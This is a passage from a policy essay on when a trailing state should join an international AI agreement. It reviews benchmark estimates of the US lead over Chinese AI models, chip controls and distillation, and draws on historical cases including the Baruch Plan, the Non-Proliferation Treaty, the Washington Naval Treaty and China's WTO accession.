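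Waiting also changes how dangerous the race is. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another preliminary draft, find that a close race can be safer or more dangerous than an uneven one. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses risky technology only if it catches up, so a wide gap is safer. If they are very hostile and the laggard is capable but still behind, it takes safety risks to get ahead, and the danger falls once it catches up. For a follower like that, the months just before it catches up may be the worst time to be without an agreement.

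## Measurements of the American lead

In 2026 most published estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. The six-month lead in Gan's example falls inside that range. The estimates differ because researchers test different abilities and use different rules for when a follower has caught up. Almost all of the researchers test released models, and a government deciding when to sign would want to know more than how those compare.

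### Turning test scores into months

Epoch AI, an American research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and measures the time since the best American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. By this method, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025. The gap was never below four months, and it reached fourteen in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4.

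A lag measured this way grows by one day each day until the follower releases a better model. Kimi K2.6, released by the Beijing company Moonshot AI on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5. The lag was therefore five months on the day Kimi came out and more than six by the end of May. The measured gap will be smaller just after a big Chinese release than a few weeks before it.

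Epoch AI more recently estimated that open-weight models were four months behind closed ones between January and late May 2026. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, while the developer of a closed model keeps them private. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this estimate is a reasonable proxy for the gap between the two countries.

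The four-month estimate depends on a generous rule. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Epoch AI's earlier estimate for open models was three months, which suggests that the gap widened slightly rather than fell from seven months to four.

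Other countries are harder to place. Mistral AI, a French company, released a model in May 2025 that scored 134.9, a level OpenAI had passed nearly eight months earlier. The margin of error is wide, but Alibaba's best model was already more than four points ahead of Mistral's. Britain appears near the top of Epoch AI's earlier table only because it shares credit for Google DeepMind, which an American company owns.

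### Different tests, different gaps

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a larger gap when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It judged the model to be level with OpenAI's GPT-5 and about eight months behind the leading American models. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model appeared only two months behind.

CAISI compares models using a method borrowed from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ converts any number into a probability. CAISI fitted these values to 35 models on 16 benchmarks, weighting five subjects equally. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 460 points above DeepSeek's model. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were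 about fourteen times better. The gap is much less visible on some individual tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing known software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 78% | 44% |
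| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% (partly estimated) |

A test cannot measure the gap between two models if both score near the maximum. Developers can also tune a model to tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. According to the same analysis, private tests may overstate the gap if testers run Chinese models through outside providers that serve them badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek's model itself on rented hardware, and it chose its tests before seeing the results. But CAISI is part of the US government, which is one of the competitors, and outsiders cannot check private tests.

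*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured only hacking ability. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks and let it attack a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched an American model released four months earlier on the short tasks and one released almost seven months earlier on the network. AISI had found gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025. It warns against extending the result to other abilities.

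CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind American models on hacking, but that overall it matched GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Z.ai had claimed that its coding level was between those of two much newer American models, but CAISI measured it well below an older one on a private software test.

AISI also could not say whether Chinese developers would soon match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that two American models made in April 2026. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, closed part of the gap. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in the simulated network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. When tested on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, K3 never built an attack that could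 run arbitrary code, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

### Chips, computing power and capability

The gap in computing power is much wider than the gap in capability. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. These figures leave out larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba and are weak evidence of national shares. National shares are also hard to define, because Chinese firms rent chips in other Asian countries and smugglers bring an unknown number into China.

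The gap in training compute can differ widely from the gap in capability, as two models show. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, an American company, used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, though it labels this figure speculative. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and scores 147.4. Moonshot, a Chinese company, used about 5.8 × 10^24 operations for Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026 and scores 148.2. Kimi K2.5 thus reached about the same level with roughly one eighty-sixth of the compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, progress between the two releases would explain less than a factor of two. Moonshot may also have had better methods or learned from other companies' models, and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently.

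Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Chinese chips were catching up with Western ones in their specifications, but that American controls on chipmaking equipment made the chips expensive to produce in the huge numbers that frontier AI needs. Their software was also unstable and badly documented. Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, and to accept the higher costs of Chinese ones when they had to.

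Newer figures suggest that the gap is large even in the chips' specifications. Huawei's next AI chip, the Ascend 950DT, will perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, while Nvidia's Rubin chip performs 35 to 50 quadrillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November 2026. Rubin also has twice the memory and moves data about five times as fast. China could make up for weaker chips by using many more of them, but that would strain its factories further.

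The United States introduced broad controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and has since tightened them several times. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay opposing the controls, lists the main rules, which also involved Japan and the Netherlands. Washington has sometimes retreated, as in May 2025, when it withdrew a Biden-era framework for controlling where companies could deploy AI chips worldwide. In 2026 the Commerce Department targeted a large gap in the controls by restricting how Asian data centres rent computing power to Chinese firms. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu delayed its releases because it had lost access to advanced chips.

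These gaps change at different speeds. A new rule on rentals can widen the compute gap within weeks, while a new factory takes years to narrow the manufacturing gap. The capability gap changes later than the compute gap, since a company may already have trained its next model before it loses its chips. A government that watched only benchmark scores could therefore miss a serious loss of computing power for months. Controls can also widen one gap while narrowing another. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei chips, which should bring Huawei more customers and experience, while DeepSeek has less computing power than it would like.

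### How much China borrows from American models

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, could explain how Chinese developers stay close with so little compute. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of using "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation to extract capabilities from American models (*As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, Korea Times, 2026). Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation.

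The uneven abilities of Kimi K3 are weak evidence for the American claim. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 did so badly at building attacks because it was distilled from other models. That would make sense, because the public versions of the best American models have safeguards against such requests, so a company copying them would see few good answers. But K3 would show the same pattern if its developer had put less effort into hacking skills. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, called Kimi a genuinely capable model.

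Benchmarks measure only the American lead, so they cannot show what share of Chinese progress comes from American work or confirm the 81 per cent that Gan inferred for diffusion.

American companies now hide more of their models' reasoning, and Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026. If Chinese progress slows sharply, that would suggest it had relied on copying American models. But the Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting chips at about the same time, so it would be hard to tell which change caused a slowdown.

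### Whether the lead is shrinking

The case for a shrinking lead was strongest in the summer and early autumn of 2026. The lead on AISI's hacking tests had fallen from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier described a general narrowing over two years, to 4–8 months on outside data. In July, Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index. In October, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the gap on the LiveBench benchmark at 3 per cent, down from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

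The 3 per cent figure compares DeepSeek's score of 81.1 with an Anthropic model's 83.4. It can't be converted into a lead in months, and the analyst warned that such rankings change quickly. By mid-September, two months after its release, Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth place because American companies had released newer models.

By late November the Artificial Analysis index looked very different, with Anthropic's best model at 65 points and the best Chinese model at 47. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks, partly by adding tests on which Chinese models do worse. Tom's Hardware suggested that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months as chips became scarcer and distillation harder. It cited an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and the rest of the nine months is a projection.

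CAISI's May chart also showed Chinese models losing ground, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared it with an independent index on which the gap was fairly steady. The evidence fits a lead of around half a year that grows and shrinks with each release better than a clear trend in either direction. If Chinese developers cannot replace the rented chips, the lead may turn out to have begun growing in the autumn of 2026.

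### AI that speeds up AI research

Many people in the field expect the lead to grow once AI systems do much of the research on their successors, because the country with the better systems would then improve faster. Whether the lead grows depends partly on whether it is measured in time or in capability. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research once models reach a certain level, and the follower reaches that level seven months after the leader. If the follower then speeds up just as much, it stays seven months behind, but the gap in what the models can do widens because more progress is made in seven months than before.

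In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the length of software task a model can complete, measured by how long a person would need, doubles about every four months. At that rate, the leader's model can complete tasks about 3.4 times as long as a model seven months behind can. If research sped up until the doubling took two months, the same seven-month gap would mean tasks 11 times as long. A lead that stays the same in months, as Epoch AI measures it, could therefore become more dangerous to the follower.

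The lead would also grow in months only if the follower passed through the same stages more slowly than the leader. If the leader went from one level to another in 12 months, and a follower starting 7 months later needed 24, the lead would grow from 7 months to 19. Scarce computing power could slow the follower, since automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments. The leader could also keep its best systems for its own research, so that the follower couldn't distil them.

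However, developers in both countries say that their models already speed up their research, so the advantage is not only American. A follower also benefits from whatever the leader publishes, including better ways to automate research. And if progress runs into a limit that faster research cannot remove, the leader will slow down first and the gap will narrow. The measurements do not yet show whether automated research is widening the lead. If the effect were already large, the lag should have grown steadily through 2026, but the figures up to the autumn do not show this. The late-November estimates do suggest a growing lag, but the new limits on chips and copying could explain that on their own.

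### What the tests leave out

The largest gap in these measurements is models that nobody outside the company that built them has tested. Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable systems for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The American lead may therefore be longer than measured. Chinese companies could hold models back too, although most of their best-known models are open-weight and reach the public soon after they are finished.

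A secret government programme would not appear in any of these figures. Estimates of computing power would be more likely to reveal one, but Scher and colleagues' estimate of the number of smuggled chips in China alone is uncertain by a factor of ten. Benchmarks also don't directly measure military usefulness, so two models with the same average score could differ greatly in how much they help a navy or an intelligence service.

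Governments' beliefs about the American lead, as distinct from its actual size, affect when they will want to sign. American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described how Kimi K3 shook that confidence in a single day. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that the new competition left the United States no room to slow AI down with excessive regulation. The joint British and American test that put K3 well behind on hacking came out a week after the model's release.

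The Chinese government's private view of the gap is harder to know. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, reported in October that the gap was around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. That shows what the government was content for people to hear, but officials may have privately estimated a larger gap. The Cairo Review essay argues that believing the other side is ahead could affect the risk of conflict more than the actual balance does. The same may be true of negotiations, since an official in Beijing who trusted the October figure and one in Washington who trusted the November projection would both see a reason to wait.

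## How states entered nuclear and naval agreements

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up under international control. The Soviet Union refused the terms, tested its own bomb three years later and eventually negotiated with Washington as a nuclear equal. China followed a similar path. Other weaker states accepted a stronger state's offer of limits on nuclear weapons or battleships, and some of them benefited from joining early.

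### The Baruch Plan

American officials disagreed about how long their nuclear monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of the country's wartime science, expected it to last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and uranium to build its own, and compared the two countries to an ox-cart and an automobile. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a working paper that draws lessons for AI from the episode, found that many officials shared Groves's confidence. Officials who expected to stay ahead for years had little reason to hurry into an agreement.

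A State Department report of March 1946 proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant capable of making bomb material. The authority would spread those plants among several countries, so that no country would start far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to negotiate the agreement, and Baruch toughened the plan before presenting it on 14 June 1946.

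In the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch promised that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over what it knew, but only after a control system was working and penalties for violations were in place. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. One of the control authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's.

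This order of steps favoured the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that Washington could have ended the process after the survey, having learned a great deal and given up very little. Truman's Secretary of Commerce, Henry Wallace, made the same objection that summer. He said the Soviet Union had only two bargaining chips, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The plan asked it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

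A follower in AI could face a similar problem. Beijing has some leverage because Washington is unsure how many smuggled chips China has. The MIRI draft would require China to declare its clusters, and it could not undo that disclosure later. The draft is fairer than Baruch's plan in one respect, because the United States would have to declare its own clusters at the same time.

Baruch defended removing the veto on the grounds that there might be little time to respond to a violation. He said another country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but a government that seized one of the authority's plants might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Gan's model of an AI pause depends on the same kind of calculation.

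On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All states would first promise not to use or make atomic weapons, and would destroy their stocks within three months of signing, according to a cable the Australian delegation at the United Nations (1946) sent home that evening. Meanwhile, a committee would study how to police production and punish violations. Only the United States had atomic weapons to destroy at the time.

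Gromyko explained why his government opposed the American plan at the UN Security Council's *106th meeting* (1947). He called the plan one-sided and said it aimed at a monopoly that could not last. He also objected that it put off a ban on atomic weapons indefinitely, because the ban had to wait for a complete control system. Three weeks later, according to the press report *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, he added that unlimited international control would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs.

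The American and Soviet governments each wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, the Americans would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls because they had sent most of their soldiers home while Soviet troops remained in Europe. The Soviet government had reason to fear opening its sites to inspectors while the United States was still making bombs. Several American generals favoured a preventive attack on the Soviet programme, and even Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and pacifist, argued for threatening one.

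The UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's principles on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Australia's UN delegation had suggested that the two opponents abstain and list the passages they disliked. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called the result a historic agreement. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and the plan went no further. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most American planners. The number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

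### Whether better terms would have persuaded Stalin

Historians still disagree about whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a better offer. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, wanted to approach Moscow directly soon after Hiroshima, and Dean Acheson at the State Department supported him. *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, an essay reposted on a blog in 2020, argues that their approach might well have produced an agreement that limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) blames both sides, saying that Stalin would not accept an arrangement that locked in the American lead and that neither Truman nor Baruch would compromise.

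The Soviet documents support a more pessimistic view. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway examines cables from late 1946 between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. Stalin agreed to add permanent international inspection to the Soviet position, but Molotov had proposed this apparent concession in response to American criticism that the Soviet proposals left out control. A scientific adviser had also warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before he saw Baruch's terms. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

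Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several factors were each enough to make the talks fail. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to Soviet leaders like a threat to their regime's survival. They think an agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945 or the two countries already being equal in military power. They admit that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

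I find the pessimists more convincing about 1946. Baruch wasted goodwill by demanding that no country be able to veto punishment for violations. The demand mattered little because other countries could have acted against a violator anyway, but dropping it would not have changed who had to disarm first. An earlier offer is harder to judge. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and begin talks before anyone had used the weapon, but nobody tried this, so we can't learn from the archives how Stalin would have answered.

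Stalin's refusal looks better in hindsight than it should have looked in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that American overconfidence and public weariness of war may have weakened the case for a preventive strike. Many American officials were so sure of the US lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. A state that trails in AI today could not count on its rival being so complacent, especially if both governments see the same benchmark scores.

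### China's route from refusal to membership

China was much further behind in the early 1960s than the Soviet Union had been in 1946, because four other countries already had the bomb. The Soviet Union had agreed in 1957 to help China build one and, by China's account, broke the agreement in June 1959. On 25 July 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Countries with years of experience could continue testing fairly easily under the treaty, but its limits would make a first test harder for a beginner.

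The Chinese government refused to join the treaty. Six days after it, the government called for a world conference to abolish nuclear weapons (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*). Under the text in Peking Review (1963), every country would have promised not to use, make, test or trade them. Gromyko had made a similar demand in 1946 for the Soviet Union, which, like China in 1963, was building a bomb but did not yet have one. Abolition would have required such a country to give up less than anyone else, although that alone does not prove the proposal was insincere.

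China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. The Chinese Government (1964) called the test ban "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" and an attempt to preserve the three powers' nuclear monopoly. It said the American nuclear threat had forced China to build its own weapons, which it would not have needed if the others had agreed to abolish nuclear weapons. American officials had discussed attacking China's nuclear sites and had sounded out Moscow, which showed no interest. According to the Associated Press report *Limited Test Ban*, China was still refusing to join the test ban under any circumstances in June 1966.

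The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union largely drafted, opened for signature in 1968. It lets nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals for the time being but requires them to pursue disarmament in good faith. All other members must renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspection. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified because it had exploded its first device about 26 months before that date.

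China could therefore have joined on the better terms from the first day. Instead, it denounced this treaty too, stayed out for nearly 25 years and acceded on the same terms in March 1992. France, another nuclear-weapon state that had refused to join, entered a few months later. China was trying to repair its reputation after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, and it gave up little by joining, because it had already carried out more than thirty tests and kept all its weapons.

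China timed its signature of the comprehensive test ban just as carefully. Talks opened in January 1994, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs stresses that China took part from beginning to end. China kept testing while it negotiated, announced its last test in the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1996), dated 29 July, and signed the treaty in September.

In the language of the earlier worked example, China had a good chance of catching up and did not lose the better terms by refusing. If the Chinese government looked to this history for guidance on AI, it would find a strong argument for waiting. But that argument depends on the treaty's cut-off date, which other countries chose. They had little to gain from classing China as a non-nuclear state when it plainly had the bomb, so they chose a date that made it a nuclear state under the treaty.

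### India and the closed list

By 1964 India had a reactor and a plutonium plant, and Homi Bhabha, the head of its atomic programme, said that year that it could build a bomb within eighteen months of deciding to. India did not decide in time to meet the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff date for nuclear-weapon states. When the treaty opened for signature, India could therefore join only by renouncing weapons that its rival China was allowed to keep.

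Indian diplomats said that the Non-Proliferation Treaty placed few duties on strong states compared with weak ones, and that it offered India no dependable protection against China. India stayed out, and in May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device in what it described as a peaceful test. The main suppliers of nuclear technology responded by forming a group to restrict exports, and India spent the next three decades largely cut off from foreign reactors and fuel. In 1996 it was one of three countries that voted against the comprehensive test ban at the United Nations. It tested again in 1998, and the United States imposed sanctions.

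The United States later reversed its position because it wanted India as a partner in Asia, and in 2008 it persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to make an exception. India put part of its civilian programme under inspection and kept its weapons, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty still doesn't recognise it as a nuclear-weapon state. India eventually got most of what China had, but only about forty years after the treaty opened, and the wait did considerable harm to its civilian nuclear industry. India probably benefited from being too large for the United States to ignore, an advantage most followers in AI could not count on.

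A cut-off date in an AI regime could be just as important. If the regime exempted existing models, as the MIRI draft does, a follower might rush to finish a large training run before the agreement took effect. The leader would then have a reason to choose an early date, even one before it announced the offer.

### Allies that signed and then bargained

West Germany and Japan both had the industry to build nuclear weapons, and both relied on American protection. Joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty meant giving up the option to build them permanently and letting inspectors into their civilian plants. Many German politicians were furious. Konrad Adenauer, the former chancellor, compared the treaty to the Morgenthau Plan, a wartime American scheme to strip Germany of its heavy industry. Officials in both countries also worried that inspectors would carry commercial secrets to competitors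 in states that faced no inspection.

States without nuclear weapons won several changes to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to open their civilian nuclear plants to inspection, although the treaty would not require it. This was a modest example of what Ikenberry calls strategic restraint. West Germany and its neighbours kept a large role for Euratom, the European nuclear agency, in inspecting their plants. The first joint American and Soviet draft would have made the treaty permanent, but after Italy and West Germany objected, the final text provided for a conference after 25 years to decide how long the treaty should continue.

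West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969 but did not ratify it until 1975. Japan signed in 1970 and ratified in 1976, after the international inspectors had agreed to treat it as well as they treated the Euratom countries. Signing kept both governments in the negotiations, and they kept up some pressure for better terms by withholding ratification. A state considering a US-led AI regime could do the same, provided the regime could start without it and did not treat states that had only signed as outsiders.

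In 1995, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty removed its time limit by extending it indefinitely. By then Germany and Japan had spent two decades building their energy industries and defence policies around not having nuclear weapons, as one would expect from Ikenberry's account of lock-in. Their alliances with the United States had also made a bomb less valuable to them, which is close to Jervis's explanation of why West Germany never built one. The treaty may therefore have confirmed a choice that these alliances had already made easy.

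### Japan and the Washington Naval Treaty

Japan also accepted unequal terms in 1922, when it was an independent naval power and no longer had an ally it could fully rely on. The United States had begun a huge warship-building programme during the First World War and had far more money and steel than Japan. In November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three largest navies scrap 66 battleships and battlecruisers, including many still under construction. Japan would keep three tons of these ships for every five that the United States and Britain each kept.

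Japan's admirals wanted a limit of 70 per cent of the American tonnage, but Hughes insisted on 60. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams without the Japanese negotiators suspecting it, so the Americans knew that Tokyo would settle for 60 if it had to. In Fearon's terms, Japan's minimum was no longer private information. Japan's limit was set at 315,000 tons, against 525,000 each for Britain and the United States.

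Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and chief Japanese delegate, accepted because he did not think Japan could win a building race against the United States. The navy was already taking nearly a third of the national budget. In return, Japan got an agreement that the three powers would not build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam, which would have made it hard for the American fleet to fight close to Japan. This was probably worth more to Japan's security than the missing tenth of the ratio.

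The limits on battleships held for over a decade, but competition shifted to cruisers, which the treaty restricted in size but not in number. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited those as well. It allowed Japan fewer heavy cruisers than its admirals demanded, and a nationalist shot the prime minister who had supported it. Officers who opposed the treaties gained control of the navy, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the first treaty. Its notice alone ended that treaty for every member at the end of 1936. Japan demanded equality in talks on a new treaty and walked out when it did not get it.

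When Japan left the treaty, it was no closer to matching American industry, but its government had changed. The new government wanted freedom to expand in Asia and regarded a lower ratio as an insult. Patell and Guest call this a type shift and worry about it in the leader, but here it happened in the follower. Japan's departure also freed the United States to outbuild it. In 1940 Congress approved expanding the navy by about 70 per cent, which Japan could not hope to match. Kato had been right about the race, and the unequal treaty had given Japan a better ratio than open competition would have.

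### How the cases bear on the two theories

Bargaining theory explains the Soviet and Chinese refusals well. Both governments expected to have the bomb within a few years, rejected rules that would have kept them from getting it, and later entered agreements as nuclear powers. The theory also explains Kato's decision, because a state that expects to fall further behind gains from locking in the terms. Ikenberry's theory fits West Germany and Japan around 1970. They were democracies with some influence in Washington, and they stayed in the treaty after getting changes to its text.

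Dependence on American protection could explain the allies' choices without either theory. West Germany and Japan were both democracies, allies and hosts to American troops, so their cases cannot show which of these mattered most. Sweden is a better test because it was neutral and had studied building a bomb for years, yet it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. It may have judged that a small arsenal would make it a target without protecting it. So a capable state outside the alliance may still join early if it decides that the capability it would give up is not worth having.

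The cases also depend on one another. China's test influenced India's refusal, and four of the decisions concern the same treaty. Writers return to these episodes because they ended dramatically, which probably gives too much weight to the states that defied a regime and succeeded. Dozens of countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without a serious prospect of building a bomb. Most governments considering an AI regime are closer to their position than to Stalin's, but almost nobody studies how those countries decided.

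### Battleships, bombs and AI systems

Governments could see whether rivals were keeping naval and nuclear agreements more easily than they could with an AI agreement. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard, and the Washington treaty worked without inspectors. An atmospheric nuclear test releases radioactive dust that aircraft can collect far away, which is how the Americans discovered the Soviet test in 1949. A test also has a clear date, so the drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could use tests to divide states into nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states. An AI regime could count chips or training runs, but no single event marks when a country becomes a frontier AI power.

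Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that revealing some AI capabilities would destroy their value. A cyber weapon, unlike a stockpile of shells, is of little use once the other side knows about it. They find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The naval treaty is consistent with this, because navies barred from building battleships could still build cruisers and submarines. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly restrained countries that did not have nuclear weapons. A ceiling on both American and Chinese training runs would require more of the strongest states than either treaty did.

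A follower that waits for equality may also wait much longer in AI than with nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe note that additional nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack. China considered its arsenal sufficient with far fewer warheads than the United States had, and could then join a treaty without matching the American arsenal. AI has no obvious level that counts as sufficient. If each further advance remains valuable, a follower may never feel it has enough to sign, and the leader may never see a safe point at which to stop.

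## How states entered trade, satellite and ozone agreements

In most agreements, the terms of entry change while a state stays outside. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was an exception, and China joined it in 1992 on the same terms it could have had in 1968. China also joined the world trade system late, and had to accept obligations that hardly any other member had. In 1990, while its trade talks continued, richer countries agreed to pay it to join a treaty on the ozone layer. In 1964, a group of mostly European countries joined an American-led satellite organisation on poor terms, partly because those terms were temporary.

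### China and the World Trade Organization

On 10 July 1986 China asked to resume its place in GATT, the postwar trade agreement. In December 1995 it applied to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), which had replaced GATT, according to the WTO's *Report of the Working Party*. It joined in December 2001.

An applicant to the WTO bargains from a weak position because any member can ask it for lower tariffs or more open markets, while the applicant gets only the access that members already give one another. The two sides write the outcome into a protocol for that country alone. The WTO's *Protocol on the Accession of the People's Republic of China* contained several obligations that ordinary members did not have.

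When China joined the WTO, it accepted a special safeguard against its exports. WTO members may normally raise tariffs against a surge of imports only if it causes serious injury to their own producers, and they must treat all suppliers alike. For twelve years, the safeguard let them raise tariffs on Chinese goods alone if they could show "market disruption", a lower standard. In 2009 the United States used it to put an extra tariff of 35 per cent on Chinese tyres. China challenged the tariff at the WTO and lost. According to *US–Tyres* (Charnovitz and Hoekman, 2013), this was the first time a country had successfully defended itself by relying on another member's accession protocol.

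Another clause covered dumping, or exporting goods below their normal price. Suppose a Chinese factory sells a product for 100 at home and 90 abroad. The difference is 10, so an importing country can add a duty of about 11 per cent. China's protocol let importing countries reject Chinese prices as distorted by the state and use costs from another country instead. If a similar product sold for 130 there, the difference would be 40 and the duty about 44 per cent.

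WTO committees also reviewed China's compliance every year for eight years and again in the tenth. The reviews ended and the safeguard expired on schedule, but the dumping clause caused a long dispute. Part of the clause lapsed at the end of 2016, and China argued that importers then had to accept its prices. *Interpreting Paragraph 15 of China's Protocol of Accession* argues that the text contains no such commitment. China brought a case against the European Union but let it lapse without a ruling. A follower that accepts a temporary disadvantage should therefore make sure the text specifies what will replace it.

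### Whether the delay cost China better terms

Waiting probably made China's terms of entry more demanding. GATT in 1986 dealt mainly with goods, but by 1995 the members had added rules on services and intellectual property, and China had to accept those too. Its growth was also a disadvantage, because some members told the WTO working party that China's "significant size, rapid growth and transitional nature" called for caution in giving it the easier terms available to developing countries.

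This complicates the advice that a rising state should hold out. A growing country has more to offer, but existing members also have more to fear from it and may ask for protection before letting it in. China could not credibly promise that its exports would never overwhelm another country's factories, so the safeguard let members protect themselves if that happened.

China would still have faced some of these terms if it had joined in the 1980s. Poland, Romania and Hungary joined GATT between 1967 and 1973, and they too had to accept special safeguards because members did not trust prices in planned economies. China's type of economy may have mattered as much as when it joined.

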